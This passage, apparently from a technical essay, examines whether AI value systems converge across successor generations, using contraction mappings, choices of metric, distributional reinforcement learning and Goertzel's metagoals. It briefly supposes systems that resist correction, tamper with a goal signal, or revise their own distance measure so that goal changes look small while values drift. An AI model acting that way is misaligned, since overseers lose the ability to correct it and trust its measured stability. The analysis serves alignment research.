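counting 1/0 as 0. This is a true metric, and the space is complete, because taking reciprocals and leaving 0 alone only rearranges the number line. Doubling x and y halves d(x, y), so the map is a contraction with k = 0.5. Errors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 lie at distances of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 from the target, while an error of 0.001 lies at 1,000. With the cubes of the reciprocals, k falls to 0.125.

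Doubling never sends two points to the same place. For maps like this, *A short proof of the converse to the contraction principle* (2000) obtains a complete metric in which every distance shrinks by *exactly* the factor k, as it does here. (The ban on cycles matters here, since x → 1 − x has a single fixed point but swaps all other points in pairs, which no contraction can do.)

The reciprocal distance fails the relevance test. If an error of a million causes a total loss, the distance is one millionth, so L must be at least a million, and larger errors push L up without limit. Nobody would choose this distance on purpose, but using a ratio can have a similar effect by accident. Suppose each generation takes four times as many actions as the last, and the harmful share halves each time. If the first generation takes a million actions, the harmful share falls from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% over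 three generations, while the number of harmful actions rises from 10,000 to 20,000 to 40,000.

### Keeping the same topology

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ... grows without bound under the ordinary distance but converges to 0 under the reciprocal distance. One way to exclude such tricks is to start from a distance people accept and allow only replacements with the same topology, meaning that exactly the same sequences converge to the same limits.

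This makes the converse much more demanding. Leader (1977), in *A Topological Characterization of Banach Contractions*, proved that a continuous map is a contraction under some distance with the original topology exactly when it meets two conditions. Every starting point must converge to the fixed point, and the convergence must be uniform in some neighbourhood of the fixed point, meaning that for any tolerance, the same number of generations is enough for every starting point in the neighbourhood. Doubling fails the first condition because no error except 0 converges to 0.

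The uniformity condition concerns systems that start close to the target but move away before returning. For example, suppose the numbers from 0 to 1 form a ring, with 0 and 1 joined as a single point, and each generation squares its position. Every start converges to the join. But a system that starts at 0.99, only 0.01 from the join, moves to 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.72 and 0.53, almost the far side of the ring, before it approaches the join from the other direction. A start at 0.9999 follows the same route but takes longer. Starts arbitrarily close to the target can take arbitrarily long to return, so no distance with the ring's usual topology makes squaring a contraction. *Even continuity and the Banach contraction principle* (1978) identifies the property such maps lack, which is roughly that a small change in the starting point makes only a small difference to the whole later sequence.

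Some maps bring every pair of points closer together under one distance but aren't contractions under any distance with the same topology. *On the Edelstein contractive mapping theorem* gives the example of integration on the space of continuous functions on the number line. In that space, a function is close to zero if it's small over a long enough bounded stretch, whatever it does elsewhere. No fixed number of integrations can make every nearby function small over a longer stretch, because some of them are enormous outside the original one.

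Philip Meyers had proved in 1967 that, on a compact space, conditions like Leader's guarantee a suitable distance for every k. In *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (2017), Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis ask how long a process takes. They object that Bessaga's metric "might not have any relation" to the distance people care about, and that Meyers's, although it has the right topology, doesn't tell you how many steps you need either. For any tolerance in the original distance, they construct a new distance that makes the process a contraction and bounds the number of steps needed to come within that tolerance of the fixed point.

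Their construction works for every k between 0 and 1, so a small k alone is not evidence of fast convergence. Take the rule x → 0.9x, which is a contraction with k = 0.9. If you measure distance by the difference between cubes, |x³ − y³|, the topology is the same and k is 0.73. With twenty-first powers, k is 0.11. Changing the distance doesn't make the system approach the target any faster. Cutting an error from 1 to 0.1 takes 22 generations at k = 0.9. Measured in cubes, the same improvement is from 1 to 0.001, which also takes 22 generations at k = 0.73.

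A distance constructed to make a process contract can still be the sensible one. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate this with power iteration, a standard way to find the dominant direction of a matrix. Their example can be read as a toy lineage of systems that each give weights to two values. Each generation doubles the first weight, then rescales both so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose the second weight is twice the first in one system and three times the first in another. The straight-line distance between the two systems rises from 0.14 to 0.20 in one generation. But if only relative weights affect a system's choices, it is natural to compare the ratio of the second weight to the first. The ratios go from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1.5, and the gap between them halves in every generation.

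The general formula for this distance uses the direction that the process converges to, so you have to know that direction before you can write the formula down. In the toy lineage, the process converges to a system that gives weight only to the first value, whether or not that is good.

### Errors that grow before they shrink

Suppose a system can have two flaws, an error in its values and a reluctance to accept correction. Both halve in each generation, but a system also adds twice its reluctance to its successor's error. The transmission map is then the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). The table follows a lineage whose first system has no error in its values and a reluctance of 1.

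| Generation | Error in values | Reluctance | Straight-line distance from target | Distance with reluctance weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 5.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.02 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.51 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.063 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Someone who measured the straight-line distance and stopped after one generation would find that the error had doubled. Weighting reluctance tenfold makes the map a contraction with k = 0.61, so the weighted distance falls at every step. Any weight above about 2.7 makes the map a contraction. A hundredfold weight gives k = 0.51, and larger weights bring k arbitrarily close to 0.5 without reaching it.

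It makes sense for the weighted distance to count reluctance's damage in advance, because that damage comes in later generations. Similarly, in Christiano's argument, the disposition to accept correction matters more than having the right opinions. However, the weighting doesn't undo the rise in the error in values from 0 to 2. If an error of 2 is enough for something irreversible, the lineage never benefits from its later improvement. The peak can also be arbitrarily high. If a reluctant system added 200 times its reluctance instead of twice, the error would reach 200, and a thousandfold weight would still give a contraction with k = 0.61.

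### Errors that an average conceals

An average can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a system faces 1,000 situations and starts with an error of 0.01 in each. In every generation, the same 999 errors halve and the remaining one triples. After four generations, the average error has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0014, while the worst error has risen to 0.81.

The map isn't a contraction under either distance, because two systems that differ only in the odd situation end up three times as far apart. The inequality in the definition has to hold for every pair of systems, and one lineage tests very few pairs. Someone who tracked the average would have seen four improvements in a row and might well have mistakenly inferred a contraction.

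With 1,000 situations the average can't fall far while the worst error grows, because it's always at least a thousandth of the worst error. If nothing limits the errors, it rises to 0.0027 in the fifth generation. If the errors are probabilities of doing harm, and so can't exceed 1, the average settles at 0.001 and the system does harm every time the odd situation comes up. (Anyone determined to call this process a contraction could measure the odd situation by reciprocals, which gives k = 0.5.)

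If there are infinitely many situations, a process can converge under one of the two distances but not the other. Suppose the error is 1 in some share of situations and 0 in the rest, and that share halves every generation. The average error converges to zero, but the worst error stays at 1.

### A precedent from reinforcement learning

A system that learns by trial and error often estimates the return it will get from each state by repeatedly improving a guess. The new guess for a state is the expected value of the next reward plus γ times the old guess for the next state, where γ is the discount factor. This update rule is called the *Bellman operator*. If the distance between two sets of guesses is their largest difference at any state, the operator is a contraction with factor γ, as Kadurha, Moutouo and Gaba (2025) prove in their review, *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement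 learning algorithms*.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) studies the same rule for guesses about the whole probability distribution of returns instead of its average. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, the rule is a contraction with factor γ in a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The rule is not a contraction in total variation, KL divergence or the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to values at or below the same threshold.

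Munos (2019) illustrates this with a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step and a discount factor of γ = ½. The true returns are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The initial guess is that the return will certainly be 0.

| Updates | Returns the guess allows | Wasserstein distance from truth | Total variation from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
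| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | eight values, 0.25 apart | 0.125 | 1 |

The guess converges to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, but its total variation distance from that distribution stays at the maximum. This is because the guess always puts all its probability on a finite list of returns, and an even spread gives any finite list a probability of zero.

Other pairs of distances differ only in how fast they show the process converging. *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) lists a contraction factor of γ for the Wasserstein distance and √γ for the *Cramér* distance, which squares the gaps between cumulative probabilities, adds them up and takes the square root. With γ = 0.99, these factors guarantee that the Wasserstein distance halves within 69 updates and the Cramér distance within 138. These rates are compatible because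 the Cramér distance between two certain returns is the square root of the Wasserstein distance, so when the Cramér distance halves, the Wasserstein distance falls to a quarter. For example, two certain returns that differ by 0.01 are 0.01 apart in Wasserstein distance and 0.1 apart in Cramér distance.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Revisit of the Distributional Bellman Operator under the Cramér Metric*, call the whole field "inherently metric-dependent". (They add that contraction in Wasserstein distances generally needs restrictive assumptions, which is hard to square with the 2017 proof, since that proof covers any fixed policy.)

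A process can also converge under a distance in which it isn't a contraction. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) shows that these updates converge in total variation if the rewards have smooth enough probability densities, correcting the belief that they may fail to. Under that condition, the total variation distance is at most a constant times the square root of the Wasserstein distance, so it goes to zero at a rate of √γ per update. The theorem doesn't apply to the coin-flip example because its reward has no density. The paper attributes the difficulty to infinite dimensions, where two distances need not have the same topology.

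Everything so far assumes a fixed policy. If the system instead picks the best action according to its current guess, small errors can make it switch actions. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, with numbers filled in, a safe action returns 0 and a risky one returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so the risky action is slightly better on average. Suppose the current guess puts both risky returns 0.02 too low. Its Wasserstein distance from the truth is 0.02, but the system now picks the safe action, so its next guess for the preceding state is a certain 0 instead of an even chance of 1.01 or −0.99. The distance from the truth is now 1, fifty times the original error, even though the error in the average return has shrunk from 0.02 to 0.01.

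When the two actions are exactly tied, some ways of breaking the tie make the guess alternate forever between two distributions. This isn't a contraction under any distance, because a contraction would bring the two distributions closer together, and here each step only swaps them. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that the rule with choice isn't in general a contraction in any metric between distributions. A developer who releases the best-scoring candidate model is making the same kind of choice, and slightly different scores could lead to very different successors.

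Researchers in this field openly design distances to get the result they want. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) first proves contraction in a Wasserstein distance, then replaces it with one that is easier to compute, modified "to obtain *provable contraction*". This seems unobjectionable because the fixed point of the Bellman operator is by definition the true distribution of returns, so any distance with a sensible topology can be used to show that the method reaches it. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that the fixed point of an AI lineage is good.

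### What survives a change of distance

Someone who believes that AI values converge can accept all these examples and reply that they concern the choice of distance rather than the process. A good deal of mathematics supports this reply.

Convergence depends only on the topology. Two people who agree on which sequences of value systems approach the right values must also agree on whether a given lineage does, even if they assign different distances to the steps. They must also agree on which first systems lie in the basin. The reciprocal distance gives a different result for doubling than the ordinary distance because it has a different topology, so a defender can refuse to consider it.

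If the process is smooth, its eigenvalues at a fixed point also don't depend on the distance. Close to a fixed point, a smooth map acts on small errors almost exactly as a matrix A does. An *eigenvalue* of A is a number λ for which some direction v satisfies Av = λv, so errors in that direction are multiplied by λ. (Complex eigenvalues, which also rotate errors, work similarly.) If every eigenvalue has size below 1, all small enough errors eventually die out. If any has size above 1, some trajectories that start near the fixed point move away from it.

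Now describe the same systems in new coordinates, where the change is smooth in both directions. Near the fixed point this replaces each error v by Pv, for some invertible matrix P, and replaces A by PAP⁻¹. Then

(PAP⁻¹)(Pv) = PAv = λ(Pv),

so λ is still an eigenvalue. The matrix in the example about reluctance has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, however heavily you weight either kind of error. The process with 1,000 situations has the eigenvalue 3, and no smooth change of coordinates removes it.

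Choosing a distance to suit the argument is legitimate, because the stability it proves doesn't depend on the distance. When every eigenvalue has size below 1, a suitably weighted distance always makes the process a contraction near the fixed point, with a contraction factor k as close as you like to the largest of those sizes. When any eigenvalue has size above 1, no distance with the usual topology makes the process a contraction there.

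The third part of the reply concerns bilipschitz equivalent distances. Suppose that T shrinks d by a factor of k, and that d′ always lies between c₁ · d and c₂ · d. Then after n generations

d′(Tⁿx, Tⁿy) ≤ c₂ · d(Tⁿx, Tⁿy) ≤ c₂ · kⁿ · d(x, y) ≤ (c₂/c₁) · kⁿ · d′(x, y).

Since kⁿ goes to zero, d′ eventually shrinks too, and its average rate per generation approaches k or better. With k = 0.9 and c₂/c₁ = 100, the multiplier on the right is 90 after one generation, 35 after ten, 1.08 after 43 and 0.97 after 44, so d′ is guaranteed to be below its starting value only from generation 44. In the example about reluctance, k is 0.61 and the ratio is 10, so the guarantee starts at generation 5, which is also when the straight-line distance first falls below its starting value.

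Any two distances that give both upper and lower bounds on regret, as STARC does for reward functions, are bilipschitz equivalent. A lineage that converges under one therefore converges under the other, even if only one of them shrinks at a particular step.

This reply rebuts the claim that stability is merely a matter of convention, but it gives less support to the claim that near misses correct themselves. The eigenvalues describe behavior only close to the fixed point, and they don't determine how close a system must start. The rule x → 0.5x + 5x² has an eigenvalue of 0.5 at 0, but any start above 0.1 grows without bound. If you replace the 5 with 500, the eigenvalue is still 0.5, but the limit drops to 0.001. The choice of distance doesn't change whether a particular system lies inside the basin, but it affects whether the basin is wide enough to include a "near miss".

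The guarantee about bilipschitz distances can also take effect too late. Knowing that the error must be shrinking by the forty-fourth generation doesn't help if systems in the fifth make irreversible decisions. The proof also uses the same two distances for the whole lineage, which may not be possible when the systems' concepts and options change.

### Speed, temporary growth and stability

When two distances give different verdicts on a process, how they are related determines how serious the disagreement can be.

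| Relation between the distances | What they can disagree about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Each is at most a constant multiple of the other | temporary growth or shrinkage, but not the long-run rate | straight-line and weighted distance; average and worst error over 1,000 situations |
| Same topology, but no such constant | the long-run rate as well | differences and differences between cubes; Wasserstein and Cramér distance for bounded returns |
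| Different topologies | whether the process converges at all | ordinary and reciprocal distance; Wasserstein distance and total variation; average and worst error over infinitely many situations |

Distances between AI systems often belong in the last row. If a lineage's weights converge, its behaviour on any given input converges too. But behaviour can converge when the weights don't, because the weights can keep changing forever among rescaled copies of the same network, which all behave identically. Similarly, behaviour can converge on a fixed suite of tests and keep drifting forever on other inputs.

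Disagreements of this kind have no mathematical solution, but the relevance condition can sometimes settle them. Suppose the first generation leaks 1 unit of a toxin, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. In Wasserstein distance the lineage converges to zero leakage, while in total variation every generation is at the maximum distance from zero leakage. If the harm is proportional to the amount, Wasserstein distance is the right one, and the harm goes to zero. If any amount is fatal, total variation is the right one, because every generation is as harmful as the first.

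## Measuring value change when concepts and options change

Banach's theorem is about applying one map repeatedly, in one space, with one distance. Real AI successors may not fit that description, because they may have concepts their predecessors lacked, options nobody had before, and much more influence.

One way to allow for this is to give each generation its own distance. Let dₙ be the distance that suits generation n, and let a be the target. Suppose each step shrinks the error by a factor k under the current distance, and switching to the next generation's distance multiplies any length by at most M. Then

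dₙ₊₁(xₙ₊₁, a) ≤ M · dₙ(xₙ₊₁, a) ≤ kM · dₙ(xₙ, a),

so the error is sure to shrink only if kM is below 1. With k = 0.8 and M = 1.5, the bound grows by 20% per generation.

The error itself can grow too. Suppose systems can have errors about honesty and errors about caution. Odd-numbered generations use a distance that counts caution errors at a tenth of their size, and even-numbered generations use one that does the same for honesty errors. In its successor, each odd generation replaces any honesty error with a caution error five times as large, and each even generation does the reverse. If the first generation has an honesty error of 1, the next three have a caution error of 5, an honesty error of 25 and a caution error of 125. By each generation's own distance, its successor has half the error, so every step is a contraction with k = 0.5. But M is 10, so kM is 5.

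### New concepts

In 1974 the philosopher David Miller showed how much a distance can depend on vocabulary. He was replying to Pavel Tichý, who had proposed counting errors to decide whether one false scientific theory is closer to the truth than another. Miller's reply, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example about the weather. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and any theory can be translated between the two vocabularies without loss.

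| Theory in ordinary terms | Errors | The same theory in Miller's terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best of these theories in ordinary terms is the worst in Miller's. Someone who grew up with Miller's terms could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither", so we can't reject "Minnesotan" for being a compound of "hot" and "rainy".

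Paris and Vencovska (2017), in *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example*, work out exactly how translation can rearrange the possibilities in richer languages. With three yes-or-no features, it can produce every rearrangement, because any assignment of the eight possible descriptions to the corners of a cube defines three new features, one for each direction of the cube. So for any false theory, some choice of features puts it one error from the truth.

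The same thing can happen with values. Suppose the right values include caring about present people, future people and animals. The first system in a lineage cares about none of them, the second only about animals, and the third about animals and future people, so the number of errors falls from 3 to 2 to 1. But a successor might instead think in terms of caring about present people, being impartial between present and future people, and being impartial between present people and animals. The first system then has only one error, not caring about present people, because it treats all three groups alike. The second has two errors and the third has three, so the same lineage appears to get steadily worse.

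Miller's argument also works for quantities. *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) repeats an example from Karl Popper in which the true values of x and y are 0 and 1. One theory predicts 0.1 and 1, and another predicts 0.15 and 1.225, so the first is closer to the truth on both. We can also describe the same facts with p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x, whose true values are 1 and 2. The first theory then predicts 0.8 and 1.7, and the second predicts 0.925 and 2, so the second is closer on both. Popper knew of no general way to avoid this problem. He wrote that one was tempted to conclude that "physics is tottering", though he didn't believe it.

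(For a fixed change of vocabulary like this one, the two distances are bilipschitz equivalent, so they agree about whether a lineage converges in the end. That reassurance fails if the vocabulary keeps changing, because each change can contribute another factor M.)

Some philosophers reply that certain concepts are privileged because they "carve reality at the joints", and that only errors stated in those concepts count. "Hot" would presumably qualify, but "Minnesotan" wouldn't. David Armstrong left it to developed science to determine which concepts are privileged. Until we know, we can't estimate which of two theories is closer to the truth. One could assign probabilities to the candidate concepts, perhaps by asking which features enter into causal relations, and average the resulting distances.

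This reply is harder to use for values. "Minnesotan" looks contrived, but impartiality is a respectable moral concept, and many moral philosophers would call it more basic than caring about any particular group. Morality also has no obvious counterpart to causal relations that would show which concepts are the natural ones.

Tichý later denied that statements in the two vocabularies mean the same thing. On this view, a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities lie next to it. "Cold, rainy, windy" is one step from the truth in the ordinary space, while its supposed translation is three steps away in Miller's, so they can't be the same possibility. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback, because two groups of researchers could study the same weather and draw corresponding conclusions, and one would be close to the truth and the other far from it. For a lineage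 of AI systems, the problem is that a successor with new concepts would have values in a different space from its predecessor's, and a contraction argument needs both in the same space.

Eyre's solution is to measure closeness in units of measurement error. If instruments measure x and y with equal and independent errors, the corresponding errors in p and q are unequal and correlated. Once you allow for this, the second theory fits 7.3 times worse than the first in both sets of terms. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, treats the weather the same way, with numbers in place of yes-or-no features, and the ordinary ranking stays the same after translation. But Eyre acknowledges that if the errors were equal and independent in Miller's terms instead, Miller's ranking would be correct.

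Weather forecasters can measure the size of their errors with thermometers and rain gauges. No such instruments exist for values, but we can still base the distance on something that carries over when the concepts change, and regret is a good candidate. If a thousand people die because a system neglects present people, the loss is the same whether we call the fault indifference or partiality. Calculating regret, however, requires applying the right values to the world as the successor describes it.

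### Goals that no longer fit the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) argues that an agent's utility function may no longer be defined when the agent changes its ontology, which is its model of what the world contains. Suppose an agent believes in classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. The agent now has an ontological crisis, because its utility function takes states of the old model as inputs and it has only states of the new one. Until it resolves the crisis, it has no utilities to compare with anybody's, so its distance from human values is undefined.

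One possible solution is to define goals over the agent's perceptions, because its senses stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people want an agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends on a signal may tamper with that signal.

De Blanc instead translates the old utility function into the new model. For each state of the new model, a map φ gives a probability for each state of the old one, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities weighted by those probabilities. A second map goes from old states to new ones. A search program chooses both maps so that, after translation, each model's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will perceive match the other's as closely as possible.

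In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five places. The best translation from ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third places. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which is the desired result.

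The same translation works less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four places, the translation would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5. The old goal did not determine whether the middle should be worth half as much, since the agent had never considered such a place.

De Blanc notes that translating to the new model and back nearly recovers the original information, but the small losses add up. Each round trip keeps about 85% of the weight on each of the two inner places and moves most of the rest to the other. Suppose one agent wants the second place, another wants the third, and both go back and forth five times. The first agent then gives the second place a utility of 0.57 and the third 0.40, and the other agent has roughly the reverse. Translation has shrunk the largest gap between their utilities from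 1 to 0.19 by blurring both goals, but it hasn't reconciled them, since each agent still prefers the place it wanted at the start.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, limited to one class of models, and impractical for large ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask which concepts can always be translated between agents. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some observations, such as the states of well-separated parts of a gas, but explain them with different internal concepts. One agent's concept is a *natural latent* if it accounts for everything the parts have in common and you can work it out from any single part. Temperature is the standard example for a gas in equilibrium, because every part has the same temperature and, given the temperature, the parts vary independently. Wentworth and Lorell prove that an agent can always recover a natural latent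 from another agent's concepts, provided those also account for what the parts have in common, and that no other concept has this guarantee.

This suggests that de Blanc's temperature goal may be among the easier goals to translate, as long as the old and new physics agree on the relevant observations. Whether fairness or consent is a natural latent of any set of observations is an open question, and many sets have none. The theorem also guarantees a translation but doesn't supply a distance. Temperature and its cube carry the same information, but which of two errors is larger can depend on which quantity is used to measure them.

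### New options

Even if every concept stays the same, new options can change which values are close to each other. The STARC distance between reward functions, for example, is defined for a fixed environment, but a more capable successor can do things its predecessor couldn't.

In an online discussion of how to measure distances between values, one commenter gave the example of an AI that spends the universe's resources on hedons, or units of pleasure, instead of on flourishing lives. If a hedon takes a thousandth of the resources needed for a unit of flourishing, the AI's values are very far from ours, but if it takes only a millionth, they could still be close.

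Suppose humans value a hedon at 1/2,000,000 of a unit of flourishing, while the AI values it at 1/500,000. For both, doubling the amount of either good doubles its value, and both spend the whole budget on whichever good gives more value for the money.

| Hedons for the price of one unit of flourishing | Humans would buy | The AI buys | Loss by human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | flourishing | flourishing | 0% |
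| 600,000 | flourishing | hedons | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | flourishing | hedons | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | hedons | hedons | 0% |

The two sets of values are the same in every row. Even if a successor inherits the AI's values exactly, regret can rise from zero to 70% when the successor discovers a way to produce pleasure with fewer resources. Further progress can then remove that regret.

A partial solution is to choose a distance that limits the loss whatever the prices are. If humans and the AI differ by a factor of f in how they value hedons relative to flourishing, the loss can never exceed 1 − 1/f. Here f is 4, so the limit is 75%. If f were 1.01, it would be about 1%. However, this limit covers only goods that both sides have already valued. If a successor invents a third good, humans and the AI may differ by any factor in how they value it.

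Another exchange concerned which situations to count when measuring the distance between reward functions. One participant defended weighting every state and action equally. A critic found this strange and argued that two utility functions are close only if they give similar expected utilities under the true probabilities of future trajectories. The reply was that realistic trajectories visit only a few states, so equal weights test whether the similarity generalises.

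Both sides have a point, but new options create a problem for each. The true probabilities depend on what later systems can do and choose to do, so nobody can know them when judging the first generation. Equal weights make the result depend on which states are listed. Suppose a system makes errors in 10 of 1,000 situations, a rate of 1%. Adding 9,000 harmless situations that it handles correctly lowers the rate to 0.1%, while adding 9,000 in which it is wrong one time in ten raises the rate to 9.1%. The system handles the original 1,000 situations the same way in both cases.

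New options can also change the values that researchers measure in a single model. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) has 4,335 tasks in which values conflict, set in 394 simulated environments where a model acts as an agent. It compared four models on matching multiple-choice questions and agent tasks, and found strikingly different value profiles in the two formats. This may be partly because multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to how models act. Either way, a researcher who tested one generation of models with a questionnaire and the next with agent tasks could record a large change in values even if their values were the same.

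### Growing stakes

More influence can cancel an improvement in values. Suppose that distance to the right values shrinks by a factor k per generation, while the harm from an error of a given size grows by a factor c. If the harm in the first generation is at most H, the harm n generations later is at most

H · (kc)ⁿ.

The product kc must therefore be below 1 for this bound to shrink.

For example, suppose an AI system makes serious errors in 1% of its uses, and people use it 1,000 times. In each new generation the error rate halves and the number of uses triples. The expected number of errors rises from 10 to 15 to 22.5. After ten generations the error rate is below one in 100,000, but with nearly 60 million uses, the expected number of errors is about 577.

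If uses grow by a factor of only 1.8, kc is 0.9, so the number of errors falls. But it keeps falling only if the lineage converges to exactly the right values. The last column of the table shows what happens if the error rate approaches 0.01% instead of zero.

| Generations after the first | Uses triple | Uses grow 1.8-fold | Uses grow 1.8-fold, error rate has a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
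| 2 | 22.5 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 171 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 577 | 3.5 | 39.2 |

With the floor, harm falls for four generations and then rises, although the error rate falls throughout. This is a serious problem for contraction arguments, because the fixed point may lie some way from the right values. As long as stakes keep growing, that gap causes more harm in every generation, whatever the value of k.

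Stakes can also grow because systems search more options. If we know only that the average error over all options is small, a successor that searches ten times as many could have c = 10, and k would have to be below 0.1 to compensate.

A defender can answer that uses can't keep tripling in a finite economy, and that once they level off, any k below 1 brings the harm down. If uses stopped growing after the ten generations above, the 577 errors would fall below the original 10 within six more generations. Better systems may also help people catch mistakes before they do damage, which would lower c.

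The answer works for harms that people can recover from. But suppose one error in 1,000 is irreversible. If uses grow 1.8-fold each generation and there is no floor, the lineage is expected to produce 100 errors in total, so the chance of an irreversible one is about 10%. If uses triple each generation, the first ten generations alone are expected to produce about 1,130 errors, and the chance is about 68%.

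### Goertzel's metagoals

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked for many years on artificial general intelligence, tries to apply the contraction theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving such a system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t. The metagoal tells the system to modify itself so that, for some fixed c below 1,

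d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)).

Each change in goals must be smaller than the one before by at least the shrinkage factor c. This c is unrelated to growing stakes.

If a system follows this rule and the space of goals is complete, its goals converge, because the steps shrink geometrically, as in the proof of Banach's theorem. But the rule doesn't determine where the goals end up. Suppose the right goals are at 0 on a line, and a system starts at 10 and moves up by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, with each change half the last. Its goals converge to 12. A system that started with the right goals and made the same changes would converge to 2.

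Mathematicians have studied maps of this kind. Abbas, Negashs and Bogale (2026), in *Perimetric Contractions and Their Iterates in Complete b-Metric Spaces*, call a map f a *graphic contraction* if

d(f(x), f(f(x))) ≤ q · d(x, f(x))

for some q below 1 and every x. They cite a theorem that, under mild conditions, repeated application of such a map leads from any starting point to some fixed point. The theorem doesn't say that there is only one. Their example of a graphic contraction is the map that leaves everything where it is, since all its steps have length zero. A lineage of paperclip maximisers that never changes its goals satisfies their condition perfectly. (Goertzel's version has a strict inequality, which rules this out on a technicality, but tiny and shrinking changes would satisfy it.)

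Goertzel argues that the metagoal makes the system's whole development a contraction on average, with a unique equilibrium. Goertzel says the metagoal shrinks the difference between two systems with different goals. But it limits only the difference between one system's earlier and later goals, so two systems' goals can each quickly stop changing and remain as far apart as they began.

A similar gap appears when Goertzel adds random disturbances and expects the goals to settle into small, stable fluctuations, like a damped oscillator that receives random kicks. An oscillator has a spring that pulls it back to one place. The metagoal acts only on the size of changes, so it damps the goals' movement without pulling them back. The goals may be more like a pollen grain in water, which friction slows but which can still wander any distance. If random changes of size 0.1 keep occurring in either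 direction along a line, the goals are typically about 1 from where they started after 100 changes, and about 10 after 10,000.

Goertzel wants goals that stay stable or change at a moderate pace, and doesn't claim that wrong goals will correct themselves. He describes his proofs as rough sketches and aims to bias systems in a good direction, not to guarantee anything. A rule that discourages large changes could be useful for a system that already has good goals. But it doesn't support the claim that slightly wrong goals will correct themselves, and it may make them permanent.

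A more ambitious version lets the system revise its own distance, because a more intelligent system will probably find better ways to judge how similar two goals are. The system must then keep shrinking the changes in its goals, its metagoal and its distance, which it measures with its current distance. Goertzel treats the distance as a computer program that can compare programs, including versions of itself.

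The contraction theorem doesn't apply directly to a distance that keeps changing. Goertzel therefore imagines a fixed "super-metric" on combinations of goals, metagoal and distance. The AI system doesn't use this super-metric, which is only for the analysis. Goertzel suggests that the three conditions, restated in terms of the super-metric, make the combinations converge.

That translation is the step that needs justification. It might be justified if the system's successive distances all stay within a constant factor of each other. Suppose the first revision changes every distance by a factor of at most 2, the next by at most √2, the next by at most ⁴√2, and so on. Together, the revisions change any distance by a factor of at most 4. The original distance could then serve as the super-metric for goals, and the changes in goals would shrink under it too, up to a constant factor.

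But Goertzel's conditions don't ensure this. They require successive distances to be close *as programs*, and two programs that differ by one character can compute distances between the same two goals that differ by a factor of a million. To justify the super-metric, someone would have to show that small changes to the program cause only small changes in the distances it computes. Goertzel acknowledges that the argument could fail if changes in the distance don't become small quickly enough.

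Goertzel also lists ways even the version with a fixed distance could go wrong. The metagoal might be too weak, the environment too noisy, or rare events too extreme. The distance could also leave out important dimensions, in which case the system "might look contractive in the chosen metric" while drifting in other critical respects. For instance, a system might change fewer words of its written goals in each generation while stretching the meaning of "harm" further and further.

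Letting the system revise the distance makes this harder to rule out. A system under pressure to keep its measured changes small can either change its goals less or adopt a distance that gives less weight to the changes it is making.

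## Measured value drift and false precision

Nobody has computed Goertzel's distance between goals for a real system, but several studies have measured how language models change over repeated revision or training. One of them combines its measurements with a stability condition that looks like the condition for a contraction.

### The Goal Drift Index

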